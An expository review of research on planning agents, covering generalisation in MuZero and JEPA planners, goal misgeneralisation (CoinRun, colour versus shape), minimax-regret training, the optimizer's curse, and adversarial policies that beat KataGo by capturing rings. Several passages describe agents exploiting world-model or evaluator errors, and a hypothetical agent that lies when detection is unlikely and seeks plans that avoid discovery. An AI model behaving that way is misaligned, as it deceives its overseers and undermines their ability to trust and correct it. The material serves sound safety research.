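Later work has partly explained the puzzle. The study of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout traced much of the limit to the learned model. A follow-up to the maze experiment, by some of the same researchers, tested new levels and tasks on a larger scale. Planning at test time also mattered much more for programs without a policy trained on the task, which became common in 2026.

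### New levels and new tasks

The larger follow-up is Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. One of its benchmarks, Procgen, is a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. Each game's rules and rewards stay the same across levels. After training on 500 levels of each game, MuZero averaged 0.50 on unseen levels, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. A model-free agent with the same network scored 0.36.

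Planning accounts for only part of that difference. The model-free agent's score rose to 0.45 when it also learned a world model but didn't plan with it. About two thirds of MuZero's advantage may therefore come from what the network learns by predicting, and a third from using those predictions to plan.

Richer training of the model helped more. MuZero's score rose to 0.64 when it also had to predict its own future latent states, and to 0.57 when it had to reconstruct the screen. In the game Chaser, ordinary MuZero's latent state contained the character's current position but no longer tracked it precisely five steps into a simulation. With the reconstruction training, the latent state retained the position. This is direct evidence that a model trained only on reward, value and policy can lose facts that a plan depends on, as the gem agent's model might lose the key. The richer training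 needed a variety of levels to work, and made hardly any difference with only 10.

New tasks were much harder. Meta-World has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or picking it up, each with its own reward function. The table gives success rates on the training tasks and on tasks the agents had never practised.

| Training set | MuZero, training tasks | MuZero, new tasks | Model-free agent, new tasks |
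|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | 97.6% | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| 45 tasks | 77.2% | 17.7% | 10.8% |

The agents did not receive the new reward functions, so they could succeed only where a new task happened to resemble an old one. The pearl presents the same problem, since past rewards do not determine its worth. Anand and colleagues suggest that having to discover the reward may be the main obstacle. They suspect that the model also contributed, because its data came from the training tasks and its training favoured features that mattered for those tasks.

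Practice on the new tasks raised MuZero's success rates to 94.1% and 76.7%, compared with 80.1% and 78.1% for the model-free agent. In the second case, where the agents had trained on 45 tasks, planning no longer gave a higher success rate after practice.

### Planners that get their goal afterwards

One way around the problem is to train the world model without any task reward and then state the goal explicitly. Many recent planners of this kind use a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in which an encoder turns an observation into a latent state and a predictor predicts the latent state after an action. Training compares this prediction with the encoding of the actual next observation, without reconstructing any image. An encoder that gave every image the same latent state would make prediction trivial, so designers add a training rule to prevent this. After training, a person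 supplies an image of the goal, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to that image in latent space.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that accurate prediction cannot guarantee that goals closer in latent space are easier to reach. Suppose that, relative to the current state, one goal lies at $(1,0)$ in latent space and another at $(0,1)$. Now suppose the encoder multiplies the first coordinate by 10, and the predictor divides it by 10 before each prediction and multiplies it by 10 again afterwards. The predictions are exactly as accurate as before, but the first goal is now ten times as far away as the second. Stretching the second coordinate instead would make the second goal the farther one.

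A learned value function can supply the missing measure. In these systems, it takes the current state and the goal and estimates how many steps lie between them. It learns from recorded movements by treating states the agent reached later as if they had been its goals and counting each step as 1, so a designer doesn't have to assign rewards.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) built this measure into the encoder, so that the distance between two latent states approximates the number of steps between them, in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*. They trained it on random movements. In one test, an agent had to reach a point on the other side of a wall with a single door. When the agent moved in small steps, success rose from 55% with a standard JEPA to 71% with the best version of the method, which allows the distance from A to B to differ from the distance back. With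 larger steps, success rose from 89% to 96%.

The same version reached 63% in mazes unlike the five it had trained on, compared with 54% for the standard JEPA and 49% for a version that used ordinary distance. That test had only 80 trials, so chance alone would often produce a gap nearly as large as the nine points separating it from the standard JEPA. Destrade and colleagues think their value functions are probably least accurate for distant goals, because training samples few pairs of distant states.

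Sommer and Schilling kept the world model fixed and trained a separate critic. Their TwoRoom task resembles the gem agent's problem with the locked door, because a point just across the wall can look close although the way there leads through a distant doorway. The planner simulated 25 steps. When the goal was 100 steps away, everything beyond that depended on how it scored the last predicted state. A standard planner that sampled 9,000 plans per decision had these success rates:

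| World model | Scoring by latent distance | Scoring by learned critic |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 13.3% | 73.0% |
| PLDM | 52.0% | 49.3% |

The result with the first model is good evidence that learned values can lead a planner through an intermediate step that no designer rewarded. The same planner gained nothing with the second model. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to move into a target position, the critic lowered success from 98.7% to 88.0% with LeWorldModel.

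They then trained another network to revise the plan, using the critic's score and the direction in which small changes to the plan would improve that score. After eight revisions and only nine simulations, it succeeded in 99.3% and 94.0% of the long TwoRoom trials with the two models, respectively. Because this network was trained inside the world model, it could learn to exploit the world model's errors. In a cube-moving task, some of its failed plans relied on grasps that missed the cube, after which LeWorldModel predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. Retraining the world model on the failures reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and raised success from 92.7% to 95.0%. Doing nothing succeeds in 56% of those trials, so the gain is larger than it looks.

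### Ranking plans and improving them

The imaginary grasps suggest that a model may be good enough to evaluate ordinary plans and still fail when a search optimizes heavily against it. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Their system scores plans by the latent distance between predicted states and the goal and, despite its name, has no learned value function.

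First they tracked a planner that adjusts its actions step by step to lower the predicted distance. They reset the simulator to the same state each time, carried out the planned actions, and compared the results with the predictions. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 adjustments and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

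Next they had the same model rank sets of eight plans from three sources, at 300 different moments.

| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and real error | Best plan picked | Real error of the plan picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long search against the model | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| A network that proposes plans for the goal | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

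Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time, so the model's rankings were no better than chance for plans from a long search and moderately informative for the proposed plans. Part of this difference could arise because eight winners of the same search are hard to tell apart. But that would not easily explain why the model also underestimated the error of the searched plans by 17.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for the proposed plans.

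Liu and colleagues explain the result by writing the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as its true cost minus the model's optimism:

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a)$$

If $\epsilon$ is about the same for every plan on a list, it cancels out when the plans are compared, and the ranking is right. A search that keeps changing $a$ can also lower the predicted cost by finding plans with a larger $\epsilon$.

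Their system therefore uses a network to propose plans and the world model to choose among them, with at most a few small adjustments. In the maze, it raised success from 67.6% for the long search to 89.1%, with about a twenty-sixth of the computation. On new pairs of starting points and goals, success rose from 74.7% to 92.0%. Carrying out a single proposal without comparing alternatives succeeded in only 44.7% of the standard trials, so planning at test time roughly doubled the success rate here, a much larger benefit than in most of MuZero's tasks.

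The drawback is that the proposing network learned from recorded actions, so it favours the kinds of movement already in the data, much as MuZero's policy does. Some of the other tasks hardly needed a planner. A single proposal succeeded every time in moving the cube and in crossing four rooms.

### Targets that no action can reach

Planners that jump between subgoals can also fail by aiming for a state that cannot occur. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes states that could never exist from states that exist but that the agent can no longer reach. In the paper's test world, an agent crosses a grid with deadly lava to find the sword and shield it needs to defeat a monster, and it is rewarded only for defeating the monster. The agent cannot drop either item, so once it holds the sword, it can no longer reach any state in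 which it doesn't.

For the gem agent, such a target might be "past the locked door, without the key". The value function would rightly rate that state highly, because the gem is there. The mistake is treating the state as reachable. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, calls blind trust in such targets a common failure and a safety risk.

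The remedy is an extra network that estimates the number of steps $D$ from a state $s$ to a target $g$. After each real step to a new state $s'$, it makes the update

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

with $D = 0$ once the agent has reached the target and $D = \infty$ if the run ends elsewhere. For an unreachable target, the estimate keeps climbing, and the planner can reject it.

The network must be trained on unreachable targets to learn this. The usual training method uses only targets that the agent went on to reach, which would teach the network that everything is reachable. Zhao and colleagues therefore add targets that the planner proposed and states from other runs of the same task. If the agent took the sword first in one run and the shield first in another, the network can learn that an agent with only the sword will never be in a state with only the shield.

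The agents trained on 50 layouts and were tested on new ones, some with more lava and some with less. One planner, Skipper, proposed impossible states about 3% of the time and unreachable ones about 5% of the time. With an extra network that checks whether the agent can reach a target, Skipper pursued fewer of these states and succeeded more often on the new layouts. The network also helped a Dyna agent, which used it to discard updates based on impossible imagined states. The network checks only whether a target is reachable, so it does not protect against a reachable target that the value function overrates.

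### How new the plans were

These programs met very different degrees of novelty.

| Program and test | New in the test | Same as in training |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero at Go, chess and shogi | Positions and sequences of moves | Rules and goal |
| MuZero in He and colleagues | Unlikely sequences of actions | Task and goal |
| MuZero in Minipacman and Procgen | Layouts | Rules and kinds of reward |
| MuZero in Meta-World | Reward functions | Robot arm and its physics |
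| JEPA planner of Destrade and colleagues | Maze layouts, starting points and goals | Ways of moving |
| Planners of Sommer and Schilling and Liu and colleagues | Pairs of starting points and goals | Environment |
| Skipper in Zhao and colleagues | Layouts | Use of sword and shield |

The evidence is strongest that agents can find new routes to a familiar kind of goal. There is also reasonably good evidence that they can handle new layouts, where planning helps but much of the gain comes from better representations. Agents pursue new goals well when someone supplies the goal and they have already moved around in similar surroundings, but badly when they have to guess the goal.

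None of the tests isolates a new kind of means. The sword and shield are only means, but they had already led to a reward in training. In the wall task of Destrade and colleagues, no designer rewarded going through the door, but half of the recorded movements went through it. Some Meta-World tasks may have called for new means, but the agents didn't know the goal either, so their failures don't show whether the means or the goal was missing. A direct test would train a program the way the gem agent was trained, so that keys and gems first appear together in the test, and run that test once with the planner and once without it.

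## Goal misgeneralisation: values that fit past rewards and misjudge new plans

Most of the failures in the previous section were failures of competence. An agent can also keep all its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of this, one of which is still the standard example.

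### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game that generates new levels automatically, so the agent has to learn general skills. The agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for touching a coin, which ends the level. In the modified training levels, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding enemies on the way.

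Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels prevented most of the agent's missed coins in the test. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to go for coins in the rest of the level too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralisation.

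The CoinRun agent was model-free. Its policy chose every action, and its critic was used only to train the policy. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images of the game. The critic gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to these values.

They then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, so an agent that acted on this value would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases, the agent walked through the wall and kept going right. The reward was for the coin, but the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the policy had learned to go right.

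### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour. It occurs when an agent gets little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to be optimising some other reward function. To make "appears to be optimising" precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent took:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

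The test compares two probabilities of the agent's path. The first assumes the agent was pursuing one of many possible goals $R$, and the second assumes it was following one of many arbitrary policies $d$. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each goal or policy. When reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal if the first probability is higher on average, and has only lost its competence if the second is higher.

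In a small grid world, this test gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting position changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Steven Byrnes uses "goal misgeneralisation" to mean a disagreement within the agent, between its learned value function and its reward function, about a new plan. In *Reward Function Design*, he points out that a planning agent judges a plan with its value function, because the reward function can only respond once the agent acts. Training makes the two functions agree on familiar plans, but they diverge on unfamiliar ones, and an inventive agent produces many of those.

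A case can fit one definition and not the other. Langosco and colleagues note that a policy could go astray even if its critic had learned the true values. A CoinRun agent with a perfect critic might still run past the coin, which is goal misgeneralisation by their definition but not by Byrnes's. When Hamrick and colleagues made MuZero choose its actions by value alone, the value function was wrong about unusual actions, and performance collapsed. This fits Byrnes's definition, at least on a literal reading. But nothing suggests that the agents were competently pursuing another goal, so the behavioural definition would class it as a failure of capability.

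In a planner, the two definitions will often cover the same cases, since an error in the value function directly affects which plan the agent chooses. Both exclude the boat that circled through the same targets without finishing its race, because it scored well on the reward function it was given and the fault lay in that function.

### Why past rewards leave the values open

Suppose a critic for CoinRun estimates value from two features:

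$$V = w_{\text{coin}}\,x_{\text{coin}} + w_{\text{wall}}\,x_{\text{wall}}$$

At the end of every training level, the coin and the wall are both present, so both features equal 1, and the correct value is 10. Any two weights that add up to 10 give the right answer. An agent with a weight of 10 on the coin and 0 on the wall values the coin wherever it is, while an agent with the weights swapped values only the wall. Further training on the same levels can't distinguish between these solutions, because the prediction error is already zero.

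The weights the agent learns depend partly on the size of each feature. Temporal-difference learning changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so if both features equal 1 and both weights start at 0, the weights end at 5 and 5. If the wall is more prominent on the screen and its feature equals 3, the weights end at 1 for the coin and 3 for the wall, and the wall accounts for 9 of the 10 points of value. The rewards are the same in both cases. Neural networks learn their own features, which makes the outcome much harder to predict, but they too can rely most on the features that are easiest to learn.

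*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every optimal policy for the second goal is very bad for the first. If a training method guarantees only that the agent is capable and does well in training, it may produce an agent that pursues the second goal. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

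In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why.

In one experiment, 100 agents differed only in the random seed used for training, which sets the network's initial weights and the sequence of training mazes. When offered a yellow gem or a green line, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. This is probably because the agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line through the red channel has trouble detecting a green one. On a plain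 black background, agents choosing between a red line and a green line split about evenly.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A safety test of one trained agent may therefore be a poor guide to how another will behave, even if their training differed only in the random seed.

### Lying and getting caught

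Byrnes gives a higher-stakes example in *My AGI Threat Model*, where a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying can produce the same history of rewards. Suppose an agent loses 10 points whenever its supervisor catches it in a lie, and so far the supervisor has caught every lie. A value function that assigns −10 to telling a lie fits this history, and so does one that assigns −10 to being caught.

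The planner now considers a lie that would gain 1 point and has a 1% chance of discovery. The first value function scores the plan at $1 - 10 = -9$. The second scores it at $1 - 0.01 \times 10 = 0.9$, so the agent tells the lie. An agent with the second function also has a reason to look for plans that make discovery less likely.

Different value functions can fit the same past rewards because the value function and the reward function take different inputs. A reward function based only on the supervisor's verdict can't penalise a lie that nobody notices. But a good world model may represent "this statement is false" and "the supervisor will find out" as separate facts. The value function can then treat them differently, even though no reward has ever depended on the difference.

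Goal misgeneralisation could also work out well if an agent came to dislike lying itself, even though its reward function penalises only detected lies. Byrnes expects the opposite, because a capable agent will sometimes lie undetected, get a reward for it, and learn that only detection is bad. Its value function then agrees with the reward function, so the problem is a faulty reward function. The example counts as goal misgeneralisation only while the history of rewards is ambiguous about whether lying itself or only detection is bad.

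Values can also go wrong through faulty credit assignment. Byrnes gives the example of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but was actually coming down with flu. If an agent similarly mistakes what caused a reward, it raises the value of the wrong concept, and its later plans will pursue that concept.

### Refusing a drug never tried

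Byrnes thinks the clearest examples of goal misgeneralisation come from people. Many people who have never taken a highly addictive drug avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. In his account, the brain's reward function would respond strongly to the drug, but the value function rates the plan of taking it as bad, so they don't take it. Some people also change the rewards to suit their values. For example, an alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

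This is good evidence that a learned value can lead a person to reject a plan they have never tried, before the plan has produced any reward. It is less clear that the value is mistaken, because a value function estimates all future reward, including the misery that addiction brings later. If a drug gave a reward of 10 today and −1 on every day afterwards, then with a daily discount factor of 0.99 the return would be $10 - 99 = -89$, and refusing the drug would be the better choice for long-run reward. A better example would be a drug that guaranteed lifelong pleasure with no ill effects. Many people would probably refuse that too, and their values would then conflict with their total future reward.

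Refusing the drug looks sensible to the person, and Byrnes argues that an AI's choices would likewise look sensible to the AI. But the programmer who wrote the reward function would see an agent rejecting what it was built to seek.

### When a better world model makes things worse

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that a more accurate world model, the usual remedy for a planner that fails in new situations, can make the planner more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. The paper considers an agent that predicts the results of its plans with one learned model and evaluates them with another. Better predictions can have this effect if the evaluator has a systematic bias. The evaluator in the paper is a learned reward model, but the argument applies equally well to a value function.

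Suppose a gem gives a reward of 1 and a glass bead gives none, but the agent's value function assigns 1 to the gem and 1.5 to the bead. The gem is in an open room, and the bead is behind a complicated lock. Either plan would actually succeed 90% of the time. A poor world model estimates only a 40% chance for the bead plan, so that plan scores 0.6, the gem plan scores 0.9, and the agent goes for the gem. An accurate model raises the bead plan's score to 1.35. The agent then opens the lock and takes the bead, and its expected reward falls from 0.9 to 0.

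The argument is only that this can happen. If the gem were behind the lock and the bead in the open, a better model could help the agent get the gem. The effect of a better model depends largely on whether the value function overrates the plans that the model makes available.

Improving an agent's world model can also change what the agent wants. *My AGI Threat Model* describes a hypothetical AI that aims to do what its programmer wants and at first represents the programmer as having one consistent set of wishes. Later it learns that people want contradictory things and that their wishes depend on circumstances. The value function now receives different inputs, so its judgements may shift even though no reward has trained that shift.

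In many current planners, the world model is still the weak point. In *AnyGoal* (2026), a benchmark that changes the goals of familiar tasks, several kinds of world model consistently failed to predict the outcomes of new combinations of familiar states and actions. One model, trained on pushing a T-shaped block into place (the Push-T task), did badly when the agent only had to move around while avoiding the block. These failures come from poor prediction. As world models improve, errors in the agents' values should account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

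No published experiment seems to test directly for goal misgeneralisation in an agent with an explicit planner. Hamrick and colleagues came closest when they tested MuZero in new mazes, using a perfect simulator to remove errors in the world model. Scores still began to fall at 3,125 simulations per decision, which the researchers attribute to errors in the values and the policy. But these agents only played worse, and the experiment didn't give them a plausible wrong goal to pursue.

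Zhao suggests that a planner that rejects impossible targets should misgeneralise its goals less often, because it is less likely to choose bad targets. However, that work was not designed around goal misgeneralisation, and a wrong target that the agent can reach would still pass the check.

The CoinRun results partly carry over to planners. The ambiguity between coin and wall was in the training data, so a planner that learned from the same levels would face it too. Its critic's mistakes would matter more, because a planner consults the critic at every decision. With the CoinRun critic, a planner would probably stop at the permeable wall instead of walking through it. Planners also count the rewards they predict within their horizon, so one that had correctly learned what the coin does might detour to a coin a few steps away. But its reward predictor would have learned from the same levels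 and might have associated the reward with the wall.

Researchers could test much of this by training MuZero on CoinRun with the coin fixed at the end of the level, then moving the coin. They could also replace the learned model with the game itself. If the argument of Ngo and colleagues applies, the agent should reach the wall more reliably with this change, but reach the coin no more often.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

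Even if rewards don't determine an agent's values, its designers might be able to predict those values from how it was trained. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with model-free agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The main analysis covers 108 agents, 96 of which then had a second stage of training with another object.

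The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. With 24 kinds of object, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on, there were 276 pairs, and each agent faced every pair 100 times. To find out whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and assumed that

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

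They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across a larger set of 298 agents, the scores identified the preferred object an average of 89.7% of the time, excluding near-ties. Training had rewarded only one object at a time, so it didn't require such consistent preferences. Because the scores come from each agent's own choices, this figure doesn't measure how well training predicts those choices.

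Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had seemed to rely on colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second. An agent that had learned to seek a blue diamond still favoured blue things and diamonds after learning to seek a cross. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the other feature of the second goal.

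To predict preferences from training alone, Brown and Young represent each agent with ten numbers, $w$, and ignore its 4.8 million network weights. An object's value is $\phi \cdot Sw$, where $\phi$ lists the object's features and the matrix $S$ describes how easily agents learn each feature and confuse it with others. The method simulates how training on each goal would change the ten numbers. If a stage with a single object runs to completion, the result is approximately

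$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\; S^{T}\phi$$

so each stage changes the numbers just enough to bring its goal's value up to a fixed level, $1/\tau$.

Suppose that level is 1.4, all the numbers start at 0, and agents learn every feature equally easily without confusing any of them. Training on a red diamond gives 0.7 to red and 0.7 to diamond. A red cross is then already worth 0.7, so training on it in a second stage adds only the missing 0.7, split equally between red and cross. Red rises to 1.05, cross reaches 0.35, and diamond stays at 0.7. Without the first stage, cross would have reached 0.7. This calculation reproduces the main pattern in the experiments, where the old value persists, the shared one grows, and the new one stays weak.

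With 57 fitted parameters shared by all 298 agents, the method predicted the preferred object 87.7% of the time, or 79.0% when the comparison leaves out how often the agent reached neither object. Both figures are for the agents used in fitting, but the method's error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 when Brown and Young tested it on training histories left out of the fitting. Random guessing gives an error of 0.368. Leaving out the first stage raised the error on the full data to 0.204, while a version that left out only the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method.

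All the agents had the same architecture, learned the same kind of task, and trained with one seed each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that repeating the training with other seeds would change some of the agents' preferences. Nobody seems to have tried the same approach on a planner, where it would have to predict the value function's errors on plans as well as its preferences between visible objects.

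### Training where the goals come apart

Two per cent of levels was enough to fix CoinRun, but designers often don't know which situations would separate the intended goal from a substitute. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose an automatic way to find them. Their method relies on regret, which is how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible return in a level $\theta$:

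$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximises the average return, which rare failures barely reduce. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, and training may stop with that behaviour in place. According to the first theorem, training can always stop this way when levels that separate the two goals are no more common than the error that training tolerates.

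Minimax training adds an adversary that chooses the levels with the highest regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the cheese is elsewhere, and the mouse has to learn to look for it. In the paper's main setting, the policy knows which level it is in, so the best policy has no regret in any level. This leads to the second theorem, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in any level the adversary could have chosen. The same bound holds if the policy meets those levels after deployment.

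The researchers tested the idea with model-free agents in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, adapted from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent used keys to open chests and could learn to collect far more keys than it needed, another case of treating a means as an end. Agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until the intended and wrong goals differed in about 10% of levels in the corner and key tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, agents trained with any version of minimax training reliably pursued the intended goal when the two goals differed in only 1% of levels.

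The best version used an adversary that edits existing levels and an exact calculation of the highest possible return. It was robust in all three worlds even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. Designers can rarely calculate that return exactly, so the method usually has to estimate it from the agent's own past results. In the key task, an agent seldom gets a high return by luck when chests are scarce, so the method underestimates the highest possible return and therefore the regret. With these estimates, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training.

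The method also works only if some training level separates the goals or the adversary's edits can create one that does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that simulators or learned world models could supply a wide range of situations. For the gem agent, the simulator would have to be able to put a gem behind a locked door.

Even then, the reward function has to be right in the situations the adversary finds, as the theorems assume. The supervisor who penalises only the lies they catch doesn't meet this condition. An honest agent would forgo the 1 point it could have gained from an undetected lie, so the method would count that point as regret and train the agent to lie.

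## What search and further reward do to the errors

Search can turn a value function's errors into bad choices, because a planner picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highest either because it is good or because the value function overrates it. Further reward can correct these errors. When the agent carries out an overrated plan and gets less reward than it predicted, training lowers the plan's value, and the agent becomes less likely to choose it again.

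### Why the winning plan is usually overrated

Suppose a planner compares several equally good plans, and each plan's score contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score of a plan picked at random would be right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score. On average, that score is too high by about 1.5 when there are 10 plans, 3.2 when there are 1,000, and 4.9 when there are a million. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

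When all the plans are equally good, the chosen plan turns out worse than its score, but the agent loses nothing by choosing it. If the plans' real values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical plan is real, and a longer search finds better plans. But a longer search can lead to a worse choice if there are rare large errors, for example if one plan in 10,000 has a real value of −10 but a score of 10.

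| Plans compared | Average excess in the winner's score (equally good plans) | Winner's real value (plans differ) | Winner's real value (with rare disasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | −10 |

In the last column, searching more plans helps up to a few hundred and then does harm, because a long enough search almost always finds one of the disasters. MuZero's scores in new mazes also rose and then fell with more search, although errors in its learned model contributed to the decline.

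Correlation between the errors usually reduces the overrating, because the part of the error that all plans share cancels out. If every pair of errors has the same correlation $\rho$, the average overrating is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

An error shared by only one family of plans is more dangerous. The gem agent with the distance-based value function overrates every plan that ends at the locked door by the same amount. Comparing more of these plans doesn't make the overrating worse, but finding just one is enough to make the planner reject the key.

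### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go programs such as KataGo search with the exact rules of the game, so a bad world model can't explain their mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

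The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed. They trained a new adversary against the defended program, and it exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

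The new adversary also worked against KataGo without the passing rule. Its win rate fell as KataGo searched more positions per move, but slowly.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary loses to amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Once the capture was close enough for the search to reach, KataGo evaluated the position correctly, but by then it was too late to save the stones.

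A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games. So the weakness covers a type of position, not just a few rare sequences of moves.

These win rates show that a large error can remain after an enormous amount of self-play if self-play rarely reaches the positions where the error matters, and that lookahead with a perfect model only partly corrects such errors. They don't measure how often a planning agent would fail without an opponent looking for its mistakes, and most planning agents have no such opponent.

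KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring. The old adversary soon stopped winning, even when the retrained program searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a variant of the same trick to win 47% of games against the program searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. The first defence was a later KataGo with much more of this special training. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo learned to defend. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type had caused the weakness. With the defenders searching 65,536 positions per move, the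 new adversaries won 56% of games against the first defence, 42% against the second and 78% against the third, all by capturing rings.

KataGo could learn to resist any particular attack with little computation, and after the nine rounds it beat every earlier adversary. But the protection didn't extend to new versions of the attack, even though a human player would find them about as easy to handle as the old ones. Further training had corrected the value function around the training positions but left similar errors in nearby positions. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still solve the problem, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

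### Whether to look for the highest score at all

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that designers shouldn't build agents that search for whatever an evaluator rates highest. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the evaluator estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. The agent aims for high estimates, and a plan that fools the evaluator serves this aim as well as a plan that makes diamonds. A more capable agent can search more plans, so it is more likely to find one that fools the evaluator.

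Turner would prefer an agent that values diamonds directly. Such an agent could foresee that an unlimited search for plans it would rate highly will turn up plans that fool it. Since those plans produce no diamonds, it has a reason not to search that way.

Other researchers have raised several objections:

- Planning is useful, so people will probably build planners anyway, and somebody has to work out how to make them safe.
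- Training an agent to value diamonds can go wrong just as training an evaluator can. Turner replies that an agent that really values diamonds will make diamonds, whereas even an evaluator that really values them can be paired with a planner that tries to fool it.
- Considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because everything then depends on where those plans came from.
- The agent decides for itself which plans would fool it. A plan that the programmer sees as exploiting an error may look to the agent like a clever idea.

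Turner's criticism applies to the planners described so far, because they choose by score alone. His alternative is much harder to apply to them. An agent can avoid a harmful kind of search only if its world model represents the agent's value function and predicts the effects of searching against it, and MuZero's model does neither.

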